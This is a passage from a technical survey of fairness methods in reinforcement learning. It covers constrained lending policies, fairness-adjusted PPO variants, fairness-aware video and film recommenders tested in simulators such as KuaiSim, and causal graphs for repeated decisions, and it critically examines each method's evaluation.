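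Some problems have no policy that meets such a limit. But if the individual reward depends only on the decision, as it does for loan offers, a fair policy always exists, because the bank can offer every applicant a loan with the same probability. The task is then to find the most profitable fair policy.

When the dynamics are known, Wen and colleagues find it with linear programming, a standard way to maximise a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. The unknowns are shares of time. Let x(s, a) be the discounted share of time that people spend in state s and receive action a. The shares have to fit the dynamics:

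Σₐ x(s′, a) = (1 − γ) P(start in s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) P(s′ | s, a).

The share of time applicants spend in a state must match the number who start there plus the number who arrive from other states. The bank's profit and each group's loans are weighted sums of these shares, so a solver can find the best combination exactly. The shares then determine the policy. If applicants spend 20 percent of the time at a certain score, and 15 percent at that score and receiving a loan, the policy accepts three quarters of applicants with that score.

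Searching over the acceptance probabilities directly would be harder because their effects multiply instead of adding up. Each probability affects both who receives a loan now and which states people reach later.

The exact method needs a finite list of states and a full model of how decisions change them. The state includes group membership, so the policy can treat applicants from different groups differently even if they have the same score. Group membership must never change. The formal definition also gives both groups the same dynamics, so a loan has the same effect on any two people with the same score, and the groups differ only in their starting scores.

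For larger or unknown problems, the same paper has a second algorithm that learns by trial and error. As Gohar and colleagues describe it, the algorithm samples many policies, gives priority to those closest to meeting the fairness limit, and ranks the candidates by reward. It then uses the best ones to decide which policies to sample next. The algorithm works on a much wider range of problems but may miss the best policy.

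Wen and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated lender that learns about each applicant from repayments. The state consists of two numbers, α and β, and the lender's estimate of the chance of repayment is α/(α + β). A repaid loan adds 1 to α, and a default adds 1 to β. For an applicant with α = 6 and β = 4, the estimate is 0.60. It rises to 0.64 after a repayment and falls to 0.55 after a default. A refusal adds τ to β, because the researchers assume that being turned down makes later loans harder to repay. With τ = 0.5, a refusal lowers the same applicant's estimate from 0.60 to 0.57.

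The researchers compared their method with two that ignore the dynamics. The first, which assumes that decisions never change the population, learned unfair policies. The second, which assumes that the population could change in the worst possible way at every step, learned fair policies that performed poorly. The value of modelling the dynamics depends partly on τ, which the researchers chose themselves. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, judged that a refusal has little effect on a credit score.

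### Guaranteeing a minimum share in a service that never ends

Discounting suits a lender that cares most about the next few years, but it suits a permanent service less well. *Long-Term Resource Allocation Fairness in Average Markov Decision Process (AMDP) Environment* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the long-run average reward, which weights every step equally.

One of their examples is a server that runs jobs for several clients who pay different prices. A policy that maximises revenue always puts the client who pays most first. To protect the others, Ghalme and colleagues require the system to spend at least a set share of its time in chosen states, such as those in which a low-paying client has few jobs waiting:

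Σₐ x(s, a) ≥ ρₛ for every state s,

where x(s, a) is now a plain share of time and ρₛ is the minimum for state s. The rule doesn't refer to groups, but a state can describe them. For example, a company could treat the make-up of its workforce as the state and set a minimum share of time for states that meet its diversity target. Resignations might then take it below the target for a while without breaking the rule.

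If the dynamics are known, this is another linear program. Ghalme and colleagues address the harder case where the learner has only a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action. Their algorithm alternates between changing the shares to raise the reward and changing multipliers that make the shares fit the dynamics. After every change to the shares, it moves them to the nearest values that satisfy the minimums, so the minimums don't need their own multipliers. Until the shares fit the dynamics, however, the resulting policy may visit some states too rarely.

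The learner also needs an estimate of the mixing time, which measures how long the starting state keeps affecting the system. Every state must remain reachable under any policy. A borrower who goes bankrupt and never applies again would break this assumption.

The test problem had three states and two actions. One action in the first state gave a reward of 1, and every other choice gave 0.1. Without minimums, the best policy averaged a reward of 0.526 per step and was in the third state 9.1 percent of the time. The researchers then required at least 25 percent there. Over 100 runs of up to 20,000 steps each, the algorithm came close to both the required share and the best reward possible under that requirement, which works out to about 0.443, or 16 percent less than without the minimum. Raising the minimum in stages from 10 to 30 percent also lowered the reward.

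This confirms that the algorithm works on a problem small enough to check, but the test included no clients or demographic groups and did not compare the algorithm with other methods. Thousands of steps is also a lot for three states, and Gohar and colleagues consider the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs one reason it is often unsuitable for real-world use. The minimum applies only to the long-run share of service, so a client could wait a very long time and still eventually receive the promised 25 percent.

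### Adding fairness to the advantage

Neural networks can represent policies for problems with far too many states to list. PPO and similar algorithms train them with the advantage, an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same state. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. Yu and colleagues leave the reward alone and change the advantage instead. Their method, A-PPO, replaces the usual advantage A with

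β₀A + β₁ min(0, ω − Δₜ) + β₂ min(0, Δₜ − Δₜ₊₁),

where Δₜ is the disparity at step t, ω is the disparity that the designer will tolerate, and the β's are fixed weights. The second term is a penalty for having too much disparity. The third is a penalty for letting it grow, and it applies only when Δₜ is already above ω.

Suppose ω is 0.05, the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the current gap is 0.15 in favour of group B. The next applicant belongs to B, and the policy is equally likely to accept or reject. Accepting has an advantage of 0.01 and would widen the gap to 0.20. Rejecting has an advantage of −0.01 and would narrow the gap to 0.14. The new values are

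accept: 0.01 − 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.05 = −0.065

reject: −0.01 − 0.5 × 0.10 − 0 = −0.060.

Rejection now scores higher, so training makes it more likely. The penalty for the existing gap subtracts 0.05 from both actions, so it doesn't change which one scores higher. In the basic formula for training a policy, any amount that is the same for every action in a state cancels out on average. Most of the penalties' effect on the policy should therefore come from the penalty for growth in the gap, although the cancellation is not exact in PPO, which limits the size of each policy change.

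Yu and colleagues tested A-PPO in three simulations, covering lending, vaccination and incident monitoring. They compared it with methods including plain PPO, PPO with a disparity penalty in the reward, CPO, and simple rules written by people. Xu and colleagues tested ELBERT-PO in later versions of these simulations.

A-PPO had its clearest success in incident monitoring. With six units of attention to divide among five sites, it did about as well as PPO with a reward penalty. When there were ten sites, it was fairer and earned more reward. CPO matched its fairness there, but A-PPO trained two to three times faster. Under a hand-written rule that sent attention wherever an incident seemed most likely, incident rates kept climbing in the ten-site version.

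In the lending test, a hand-written rule that enforced equality of opportunity was the fairest, but it was given the true credit-score distribution and repayment probabilities. A-PPO earned more than this rule and came close to its fairness while using only each applicant's score and group. CPO was also among the fairest but did not make a profit. In the vaccination test, A-PPO was no fairer than PPO with a reward penalty and earned slightly less reward.

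In the lending test, both fairness-aware versions of PPO made more profit than plain PPO, which had no fairness term. Adding a fairness term can't raise the maximum possible profit, so plain PPO must have failed to find the most profitable policy. Yu and colleagues observe that the fairer policies made more loans, which suggests that plain PPO had learned to make too few. Some of the differences between methods may therefore come from how well each training run went.

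A-PPO relies on hand-chosen weights, although Yu and colleagues object to reward penalties because someone has to choose the weight and others can question the trade-off it builds in. They gave the ordinary advantage a weight of 0.05 in incident monitoring and 0.6 in vaccination, and the fairness weights also differed between the two. These weights stay fixed during training, whereas a Lagrange multiplier adjusts to meet a stated limit.

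The learner must also be able to calculate the disparity at every step. In the lending test, this means counting rejected applicants who would have repaid, which a simulator can do but a bank can't. Xu and colleagues later used A-PPO as a baseline in their lending test, where it was one of the two fairness-aware versions of PPO that had more bias than ELBERT-PO.

### Overriding unfair decisions

A-PPO aims for equal decisions, but these can leave credit scores unequal. Hu and colleagues built F-PPO to pursue equality in both decisions and scores. It corrects individual decisions to keep recent acceptance rates equal, and separately changes the advantage to bring the groups' score distributions together.

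The correction, called action massaging, comes after the policy chooses an action and before the system carries it out. The algorithm switches to a different action if doing so would reduce the disparity over a recent window (300 steps in the lending test) and the policy gave the two actions similar probabilities. For example, if the allowed difference is 0.2, the algorithm can replace an acceptance with a rejection when the policy gave them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, but not when the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1. The policy learns from the corrected decisions, so it should need fewer corrections over time.

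Hu and colleagues say the allowed difference protects profit because it limits corrections to decisions the policy is unsure about. In their lending test, however, the allowed difference stays at zero until iteration 17, then grows to about 0.5 by iteration 63 and above 0.99 by iteration 350, where their training plot ends. By then, the algorithm can reverse even a decision the policy would make 99 percent of the time, so the limit barely protects profit, and the policy has to learn to avoid corrections.

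The change to the advantage depends on whether the recent disparity is within a tolerance (0.05 for lending) and whether the distance between the groups' score distributions is shrinking.

| | Scores move closer | Scores move apart |
|---|---|---|
| Recent disparity within the tolerance | Advantage rises | No change |
| Recent disparity above the tolerance | No change | Advantage falls |

When the two aims conflict, the method follows the ordinary advantage. Both parts of the method require each applicant's group membership, and Hu and colleagues generally allow the policy to use it as well.

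Closer score distributions should also make later decisions more equal. Hu and colleagues prove that if a decision rule changes smoothly with the score, the gap in acceptance rates is at most the rule's steepest slope times the Wasserstein distance between the groups' score distributions. For example, if the chance of acceptance changes by at most 0.2 percentage points per point of credit score, and the distance is 20 points, the acceptance rates can differ by at most 4 percentage points. A strict cut-off has no such bound. If everyone in one group scores 649 and everyone in the other scores 651, a cut-off of 650 accepts none of the first group and all of the second.

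Hu and colleagues compared F-PPO with A-PPO, plain PPO and hand-written rules in their own versions of the three simulations. In the lending test, all the methods earned similar rewards. F-PPO, A-PPO and the equality-of-opportunity rule kept the recent disparity below 0.1, while plain PPO produced a much larger one. But the gap between the groups' scores shrank under F-PPO and grew under A-PPO, which did worst on this measure.

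F-PPO also had the best long-term fairness in the other two tests, incident monitoring and vaccination, where the researchers compared incident rates between sites and health between two communities. A-PPO had the most equal short-term decisions in both, but it earned the lowest reward in vaccination and one of the lowest in incident monitoring. It did better in Yu and colleagues' own tests, although the two papers measure fairness differently. In incident monitoring, for example, Yu and colleagues compare the share of incidents discovered at each site, while Hu and colleagues' short-term measure requires equal attention to every site, regardless of how many incidents it has.

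The comparison on long-term fairness favours F-PPO because A-PPO has no term for the distance between the groups' scores. The result is therefore stronger evidence that equal decisions and equal outcomes need separate targets than that F-PPO is the better learning algorithm. When Hu and colleagues removed action massaging and kept only the long-term fairness term, the policy no longer kept its short-term decisions equal during training.

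Another approach makes group fairness at every step a constraint in the learning problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) provides algorithms for this with theoretical guarantees, but only for repeated episodes with few enough states and actions to list in a table.

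## How are reinforcement-learning policies used to keep recommendations fair?

Researchers can pose the same kind of constrained problem for a recommender as for a lender, with exposure in place of loans. But a recommender chooses among thousands of items. Unlike a lender's decisions, its choices can also change which group an item belongs to. For example, an obscure film is no longer obscure once a service has promoted it often enough.

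### Limiting how often popular items appear

*Towards Long-term Fairness in Recommendation* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces fairness-constrained policy optimisation (FCPO), a method for cases where items change groups as their exposure changes. It labels the 20 percent of items with the most exposure as popular and the other 80 percent as long-tail. To see why the labels need to change, suppose items A and B are popular, C and D are long-tail, and the service always recommends one item from each group. If users click on D more often than on C, the service will soon show D every time and C never, although the two groups still get equal exposure. FCPO would eventually relabel D as popular. Earlier adaptive methods such as FairCo, a controller for rankings, updated their estimates of what users like but kept the groups fixed.

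FCPO treats recommendation as a constrained MDP. The state consists of the user's profile and the last five items the user responded to positively. A recurrent neural network reads these items in order and condenses this history into a vector. The action is a list of K items. The reward is the number of items the user clicks, and the cost is the number of popular items in the list. When the user clicks an item, it replaces the oldest one in the history, so each recommendation can change the next state.

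Let P be the number of popular items in a list, which leaves K − P long-tail items. The fairness rule limits the ratio between them:

P / (K − P) ≤ α.

Multiplying both sides by K − P gives P ≤ αK − αP, and collecting the terms in P gives (1 + α)P ≤ αK. The limit on popular items is therefore

P ≤ α′K, where α′ = α / (1 + α).

For example, α = 1 allows as many popular items as long-tail ones. Then α′ is 0.5, so a list of 20 can contain at most ten popular items.

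FCPO trains with a looser constraint than this. It caps only the discounted total of popular items over a whole session, at the total that would result if every list were exactly at the limit, so one list can exceed the limit if others stay far enough below it.

FCPO trains three neural networks, an actor and two critics. The actor turns the state into a description of an ideal next item, with some randomness to explore different options, and recommends the real item that best matches this description. One critic estimates how many clicks will follow from a given state, and the other estimates how many popular items will be recommended. FCPO uses these estimates to compute two advantages for each recommendation, one for clicks and one for popular items.

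The actor then learns by constrained policy optimisation (CPO). Each update searches for the change that should raise clicks the most while keeping the predicted number of popular items within the limit. The new policy must also stay within a "trust region" close to the old one, because the critics' estimates come from the old policy's behaviour and become unreliable far from it. If a proposed change fails any of these tests, the algorithm shrinks it and checks it again. Suppose the limit is 40 popular items per 100 recommendations and the current policy shows 38. A change that should add six clicks and four popular items would break the limit. Half of that change should add about three clicks and two popular items, so the algorithm can accept it.

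### How strict the limits were

Popular items are 20 percent of the catalogue, so demographic parity requires them to make up 20 percent of recommendations, which means α = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and α′ = 0.2. Ge and colleagues tested α′ values of 1, 0.8 and 0.4, all looser than parity. At 0.4, the average popular item can still get 2.7 times as much exposure as the average long-tail item, and at 0.8 it can get 16 times as much. At 1, the constraint has no effect because a list may consist entirely of popular items.

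The tests used two versions of MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, one with 100,000 ratings and the other with a million. The researchers trained each method on the earlier part of every user's history and checked its recommendations against the later part. The table gives the results for lists of 20 films. NDCG measures accuracy, with more credit for correct recommendations near the top of the list. The Gini index measures how unequally exposure is spread across individual films. It is 0 when all films get equal exposure and close to 100 percent when one film gets all of it.

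| Dataset | α′ | Popular films' share of recommendations | Gini index | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 1 | 85.9% | 96.8% | 9.3% |
| | 0.8 | 65.5% | 94.8% | 7.1% |
| | 0.4 | 36.9% | 73.2% | 2.9% |
| MovieLens-1M | 1 | 91.7% | 99.3% | 6.4% |
| | 0.8 | 71.4% | 97.4% | 5.1% |
| | 0.4 | 61.4% | 87.7% | 3.5% |

Ge and colleagues report that FCPO was more accurate than four recommenders with no fairness rule, but they made this comparison at α′ = 1, where FCPO's fairness constraint allows everything. The result is therefore evidence that FCPO learns users' tastes well, but not that fairness is compatible with accuracy. At the same setting, FCPO also recommended fewer popular films in lists of 20 than the other methods did, a difference the constraint can't have caused.

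NDCG fell by 69 percent on MovieLens-100K and by 45 percent on MovieLens-1M between the loosest and strictest settings. Some of this loss may come from the test itself, which counts a recommendation as correct only if the user went on to rate the film. Few people rate obscure films, sometimes only because they were never shown any.

On MovieLens-1M, the strictest policy also exceeded its limit, with popular films making up 61.4 percent of recommendations instead of at most 40 percent. The paper does not explain why. CPO relies on approximations, which may have contributed. Even if the policy met the limit on sessions that began with users' earliest clicks, it may not have carried over to the test sessions, which began with later clicks.

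The middle setting, α′ = 0.8, is the best evidence for FCPO. On both datasets, it was more accurate than all three versions of Fairness of Exposure (FOE), a method that reorders another recommender's list under a fairness constraint, and it recommended far fewer popular films. However, FOE spread exposure more evenly between individual films, with Gini indexes of 83 to 90 percent on MovieLens-100K against FCPO's 94.8. FCPO had moved exposure from popular films to only a small part of the long tail.

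The labels stayed fixed in these tests, but Ge and colleagues also ran a 400-step test in which the labels changed as exposure accumulated and FCPO kept learning. They compared FCPO with a version of FOE that recommended films in four rounds of 100 steps and updated the labels only between rounds. FOE's fairness soon stopped improving within each round. FCPO ended with more equal exposure and a lower share of popular films. It was also more accurate throughout, though its results fluctuated more.

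Besides adapting faster, FCPO had the advantage in this test of choosing from the whole catalogue. To save computing time, FOE could choose only from the 200 films that matrix factorisation ranked highest, and matrix factorisation recommended almost only popular films. The test therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of changing labels, and Ge and colleagues leave open whether the gap between the methods would eventually close.

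### FairRec and MoFIR

*A Survey on Fairness-aware Recommender Systems* (2023) explains that FairRec, another early method, has its policy observe the user's preferences combined with the current fairness of the system, and measures exposure by weighted proportional fairness. In its usual form, this measure multiplies the logarithm of each group's exposure by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights are equal, doubling a group's share from 1 to 2 percent counts as much as doubling it from 20 to 40. The measure is highest when the shares are proportional to the weights, so with weights of 1 and 3 the best shares are 25 and 75 percent.

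FCPO needs retraining for every value of α′. *Toward Pareto Efficient Fairness-Utility Trade-off in Recommendation through Reinforcement Learning* (Ge et al., 2022) introduces MoFIR, which avoids this. MoFIR's network takes the desired balance between fairness and clicks as an extra input, so a service can train it once, compare the results of many balances and then choose one.

### Simulated viewers

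Logged data can't show how a viewer would have reacted to a video the old system never recommended, or whether a different recommendation would have made the viewer stay longer. *A Survey on the Fairness of Recommender Systems* (2022) lists poor stability and the difficulty of evaluating with offline data as weaknesses of reinforcement learning in this field. Many researchers therefore train and test their policies on simulated users.

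KuaiSim (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used simulator built from the logs of the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou. The logs are unusually suitable because the app sometimes replaced a recommended video with a random one, so they include reactions to videos that its own algorithm would seldom have chosen. According to the paper's appendix, the app made about 1.19 million such replacements, across 7,583 videos.

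KuaiSim has three parts. A neural network trained on the logs predicts whether a user will click, like or otherwise respond to each recommended video. A patience score starts at the maximum session length and falls after every recommendation, faster when the user is dissatisfied, and the session ends when it runs out. A third model predicts how many days later the user will return.

Zhao and colleagues tested how well the simulator predicts clicks. It scores a video that a user clicked above one that the user didn't 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It did better than four other simulators that they rebuilt on the same data, but it leaves much of users' behaviour unexplained.

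In the original KuaiSim, users leave because they are dissatisfied with what they see. Zhao and colleagues list fairness among the problems that their simulator does not cover. Later researchers added a rule that makes users leave when recommendations are unfair. For example, in *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation*, Xia, Shi and colleagues (2026) end the session as soon as the system recommends three videos in a row from the most popular 20 percent. They built their simulation with a different library, *EasyRL4Rec* (2024). According to *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026), users in that library's own version of the Kuaishou data leave because of repeated content tags, whether or not the videos are popular.

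### A policy that sets the weights and a policy that picks the videos

Clicks give immediate feedback, but fairness develops over many recommendations, so several recent methods use two policies. A high-level policy decides how much weight to give fairness, and a low-level policy uses that weight to choose videos.

Lu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Fairness-aware Interactive Recommendation*, add the idea that how much exposure a video needs depends on its age. In two Kuaishou datasets, KuaiRec and KuaiRand, they measured engagement by how much of a video people watch and found that more than 90 percent of videos peaked within seven days. They divide a video's life into growth, maturity and decline. Among popular videos, engagement was 43 percent lower in decline than in growth on KuaiRec and 16 percent lower on KuaiRand. A rule that treats all long-tail videos alike would give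 some exposure to videos that people no longer want to watch.

Their method, LHRL, first classifies each video's stage from its engagement history. The high-level policy then looks at the user's state and sets one weight each for popular and long-tail videos, and one for each stage. The low-level policy estimates how interested the user would be in each video, and the system calculates

score = interest × group weight × (1 + stage weight).

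Suppose the weights are 0.3 for popular videos, 0.7 for long-tail ones, 0.4 for growth and 0.1 for decline. A popular video in decline with an interest of 0.9 scores 0.9 × 0.3 × 1.1 = 0.30. A growing long-tail video with an interest of 0.6 scores 0.6 × 0.7 × 1.4 = 0.59, so the system is more likely to recommend the long-tail video.

PPO trains both policies. The low-level policy earns rewards only for clicks. The high-level policy earns the same rewards plus bonuses for showing long-tail videos and videos at promising stages. Lu and colleagues call the weights on these bonuses fairness constraints, but the weights don't cap anything as α′ does in FCPO. The high-level policy can still favour popular videos whenever the extra clicks add more reward than the lost bonuses would have.

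The researchers tested LHRL in a version of KuaiSim with sessions of at most 20 interactions. DeepFM, a model trained on the logs, simulated the clicks, and users left early if recommendations were unsatisfying or unfair. The table shows some of the results on KuaiRec. HER4IF is an earlier two-level method for fairness, SAC4IR encourages fairness by rewarding varied choices, and BCQ and TD3 are general algorithms with no fairness objective. The exposure gap is the absolute difference in exposure between popular and long-tail videos.

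| Method | Interactions per session | Reward per recommendation | Exposure gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LHRL | 17.8 | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| HER4IF | 16.1 | 0.89 | 0.010 |
| SAC4IR | 15.0 | 0.79 | 0.012 |
| TD3 | 14.7 | 0.81 | 0.140 |
| BCQ | 13.3 | 0.73 | 0.018 |
| FCPO | 9.9 | 0.72 | 0.609 |
| MoFIR | 8.7 | 0.55 | 0.755 |

LHRL had the longest sessions, the highest rewards and the smallest gap. Its total reward per session was 13 percent higher than HER4IF's, mostly because its sessions were longer. Its reward per recommendation was only 1 percent higher. LHRL also did best on KuaiRand, with 15.4 interactions per session and a gap of 0.184, compared with 13.9 and 0.220 for HER4IF. But the KuaiRand results varied so much between the five training runs that the difference could easily be due to chance. For both methods, the standard deviation of session length was about 3 interactions, and the standard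 deviation of the gap was larger than the gap itself.

Lu and colleagues also removed parts of LHRL to see what each contributes. These are the session lengths, with the exposure gaps in brackets:

| | KuaiRec | KuaiRand |
|---|---|---|
| Full LHRL | 17.8 (0.009) | 15.4 (0.184) |
| No lifecycle rewards | 15.3 (0.037) | 12.3 (0.459) |
| One policy instead of two | 10.7 (0.330) | 10.5 (0.617) |
| Neither | 10.3 (0.462) | 9.1 (0.821) |

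On KuaiRec, lifecycle rewards added only 0.4 interactions to a single policy but 2.5 to a two-level pair. The two-level structure made a much larger difference than the rewards did. However, the high-level policy also supplies the weights for popular and long-tail videos, so removing it removes the most direct way to promote the long tail. A single policy with an adjustable weight on popularity would be a better test of whether the method needs two levels.

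Adding lifecycle rewards to older methods helped less. FCPO's sessions on KuaiRec grew from 9.9 to 10.6 interactions, and SAC4IR's from 15.0 to 15.4. On KuaiRand, SAC4IR's total reward stayed about the same.

LHRL also learned to treat the stages differently from how its designers first intended. They proposed the method partly because new videos risk missing out on exposure when they need it most. As training went on, the policy showed more mature videos and fewer declining ones, but exposure for growing videos stayed low and steady. This suits viewers, who get videos of proven appeal, better than people who have just uploaded one.

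### Cleaning the viewing history

A user's history reflects what the system chose to show as well as what the user likes. Lu, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fairness Begins with State* that this makes fairness seem to require a larger sacrifice than it does, because the policy treats past exposure as taste. They report that a video's popularity explains more than 85 percent of the variation in its reward. But they measure popularity by the number of users who were shown a video, and reward by the number who played it. If people like two videos equally and the app shows one to ten times as many people, about ten times as many will play it. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that histories bias the policy.

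Their method, DSRM-HRL, tries to clean the state with a diffusion model, a type of neural network best known for generating images. During training, the researchers add random noise to the vector that represents a user's history, and the network learns to predict that noise. The trained network then removes noise from the vector in a series of small steps, and the policies use the result.

It isn't obvious why this should remove popularity bias. As the paper points out, the bias is systematic, unlike random noise. The histories the network learns from already contain it, and nothing in the training objective separates what users like from what they were shown, so the case for the method has to rest on its results.

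After cleaning the state, a high-level policy chooses two weights and a low-level policy scores each video:

score = accuracy weight × match with the user − fairness weight × log(popularity).

Because of the logarithm, a rise from 10 views to 100 costs a video as much as a rise from 1,000 to 10,000.

In sessions of at most 30 interactions, users stayed for an average of 26.6 on KuaiRec and 24.1 on KuaiRand, with exposure gaps of about 0.01. Average session lengths were 23.2 and 19.2 without the diffusion model, and 24.3 and 21.8 with the diffusion model but only one policy. Adding the diffusion model to an older fairness method, DNaIR, without changing its policy design or rewards, lengthened sessions on KuaiRec by 18 percent and shrank the exposure gap by 88 percent. Cleaning the state with the diffusion model therefore helped in the simulator, whatever the reason. But with 500 cleaning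 steps instead of 10 to 30, the average session on KuaiRec fell to 14.7 interactions, perhaps because the vectors lost the details that distinguish one user from another.

The advantage shrank when the researchers raised the maximum to 50 interactions. On KuaiRec, DSRM-HRL averaged 34.9 interactions with a gap of 0.044, while BCQ, which has no fairness objective, averaged 34.1 with a gap of 0.037. The diffusion model nearly doubled the training time.

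### When unfairness ends the session

LHRL, DSRM-HRL and HRL4PFG (from Xia and colleagues) all seem to make recommendations fairer and keep users watching longer. Four researchers, including Lu and Shi, worked on all three methods, and in all three simulations users leave early when they see too many popular videos. Because of this rule, a policy that shows fewer popular videos gets longer sessions, which bring more clicks. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that DSRM-HRL's sessions are longer because it avoids these early exits, but they still treat session length as a measure of user satisfaction.

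The effect of the rule is clearest in Xia and colleagues' results, where users stayed longer with recommenders that earned less reward per recommendation. Viewers who cared mainly about the videos would have stayed longer with the recommenders that earned more. On KuaiRand, a recommender called SQN, which has no fairness objective, earned the highest reward per recommendation of any method, 0.42, but its sessions ended after about four interactions out of a possible 30. HRL4PFG earned 0.36 per recommendation, and its users stayed for 28 interactions. On KuaiRec, users stayed with SAC4IR for 23 interactions and with SQN for 14, although SQN earned four times as much reward per recommendation.

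Across the 12 methods in the LHRL tests, longer sessions also tend to go with smaller exposure gaps, with a correlation of −0.95 on KuaiRec and −0.88 on KuaiRand. These correlations don't show how much of the link is due to the exit rule, since a method that learns well may do better on both measures.

The exit rule doesn't fully explain the differences in session length. LHRL, HER4IF, SAC4IR and BCQ all have gaps below 0.02 on KuaiRec, yet their sessions range from 13.3 to 17.8 interactions. Among these four, the methods with higher rewards per recommendation have longer sessions, so LHRL's lead over the next-best methods probably comes from choosing videos that the simulated users like more. The exit rule matters most for LHRL's much larger lead over methods such as FCPO and MoFIR.

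A policy can also satisfy the rule without being very fair. If a session ends after three popular videos in a row, the system can repeatedly show two popular videos and then one long-tail video. Popular videos then get two thirds of all recommendations, and each gets on average eight times as much exposure as a long-tail video. The long-tail videos can also come from the same small set every time. HRL4PFG gradually steers users' tastes towards long-tail videos, and it had the lowest Gini index of the methods in its tests. But in sessions of up to 30 interactions on KuaiRec, that index was still 98.2 percent, which is as concentrated as if 60 of the 3,327 videos shared all the exposure equally and the rest got none.

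The exposure gap in the LHRL and DSRM-HRL tests may be misleading too. Lu and colleagues define it as the difference between the average proportions of popular and long-tail items in recommendation lists. If these are shares of all recommendations, as gaps of up to 0.95 suggest, a gap of zero means that each group gets half. Because popular videos make up only a fifth of the catalogue, a popular video would then still get four times as much exposure, on average, as a long-tail video. Demographic parity, where popular videos get 20 percent of recommendations and the rest get 80 percent, would give a gap of 0.6.

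Other assumptions about users also affect the results. Si and Wei (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets*, rewrote KuaiSim's exit rule so that patience falls by 2 when a user likes none of the recommended items, and by either 1 or 0.4 when the user likes at least one. With the 0.4 setting, several methods reached the maximum of 48 interactions on MovieLens data, so they could not be compared by session length. Si and Wei also noticed that simulated clicks varied little from one user to another. If almost everyone clicks on the same videos, a system can replace popular videos with a few widely liked long-tail ones without losing many clicks. This might be harder with real viewers whose tastes differ more.

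Xia and colleagues and the DSRM-HRL paper base the exit rule on earlier work with simulators, not on observations of people leaving, though real viewers may tire of popular videos. Xia and colleagues varied the number of consecutive popular videos that ends a session from two to six. HRL4PFG stayed ahead each time, but they did not test it without the rule. FCPO's MovieLens tests had no such rule, and stricter fairness came with a large loss of accuracy, though missing ratings may exaggerate that loss. Running LHRL and DSRM-HRL with KuaiSim's original users, who leave only when they are dissatisfied, would better show how much their fairness reduces clicks.

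## What do causal models add to decisions about people?

Causal models help distinguish the possible causes of a gap between two groups. Reinforcement-learning methods can shrink the gap without identifying its cause. For example, group A's credit scores may be lower than group B's because they were lower before the bank made any decisions, because the bank treats the groups differently, or because the same loan helps members of A less. The bank can remove its own bias by changing its lending rule, but that may not close a gap that has other causes.

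### A causal graph for repeated decisions

A time-lagged causal graph contains a copy of each variable for every round. For a lender, an arrow from the applicant's group to the first credit score represents everything that made the two groups' scores differ before the bank's first decision. In each round, an arrow runs from the score to the decision, and another runs from the group to the decision if the bank considers group membership. The current score and the decision both have arrows to the next score. Some versions also have arrows from the group to every later score, because the same decision may affect the two groups differently.

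Suppose every applicant has either a high or a low score. At first, 40 percent of group A and 70 percent of group B have high scores. The bank ignores group membership and accepts 90 percent of high scorers and 30 percent of low scorers. The next score depends only on the current score and the decision:

| Current score and decision | Chance of a high score next round |
|---|---|
| High, accepted or refused | 90% |
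| Low, accepted | 50% |
| Low, refused | 10% |

After one round, 49.2 percent of A and 69.6 percent of B have high scores, so the gap has narrowed from 30 percentage points to 20.4.

Deploying a new policy is a soft intervention, because it replaces the rule behind every decision. If the bank accepted every low scorer, the table would still apply, and the gap after one round would be 12 points. Changing a person's group is a hard intervention, because it sets the group to A or B. Researchers can apply this change along every arrow from the group or only some. For example, they might give a member of A the first score they would have had in B, while the bank still treats the person as a member of A.

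### Can a model change someone's race or sex?

A bank can try out a new policy, but nobody can change an applicant's race to see what happens. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2020) includes a model of lending that treats race as a cause of credit score. The paper acknowledges that critics object to treating race as a cause of social position because society itself assigns people to races. *What Hides behind Unfairness?* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) accepts that changing someone's identity is generally impossible, but argues that researchers can still estimate the effects of identity under suitable assumptions about the causal structure.

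This answers the practical objection better than the conceptual one. If race consists partly of how schools, employers and lenders treat people, it isn't clear what should stay the same when a model changes a person's race. With a different race, the same applicant might have grown up in a different neighbourhood and gone to a different school. The problem is smallest for the arrow from group to decision, because a researcher can send a bank two applications that differ only in the applicant's stated group. It is greatest for the arrow from group to first score, which covers a person's whole life before the first application.

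### Testing a policy before using it

Creager and colleagues proposed causal graphs as a common language for research on lending, hiring, policing and recommendation, where each study had tended to use its own kind of model. They redrew several published models as causal graphs. One, by Hashimoto and colleagues, describes a service such as speech recognition, whose users may leave when it makes mistakes. The groups it serves worst then shrink, and its overall accuracy can improve simply because fewer of the people it misunderstands still use it.

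With a causal graph, researchers can change one organisation's rule and keep the rest of the model. Creager and colleagues added a credit bureau that raises every score below 600 to 600 to the lending model of Liu and colleagues. When the bank's cut-off for the minority group was below 600, this change made the group's average outcome worse, although it appears to help the group, which has more low scores. The outcome got worse because the bank lent to people with raised scores who were unlikely to repay. The bureau's change had a larger effect when the bank followed demographic parity than when it followed equality of opportunity, because demographic parity led the bank to lend to more of these people.

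The researchers also ran the lending model for several rounds with incorrect repayment probabilities, applying one set to both groups instead of giving each its own. The bank's profit barely changed, but the effects on the two groups' scores were more sensitive to the error. A bank that checked its model only against its profits could therefore miss a serious mistake about its borrowers.

The bank often has only records from an old policy, which seldom lent to people with low scores. Creager and colleagues used a doubly robust estimate, which starts with a fitted model's prediction and corrects it with the results of actual loans. The correction gives more weight to the kinds of loans the old policy seldom made. Suppose the fitted model predicts a profit of 0.2 per loan at a score of 620, but the bank lent to one in ten applicants with that score and earned only 0.1 per loan. Each of those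 loans counts ten times in the correction, which lowers the estimate to 0.1.

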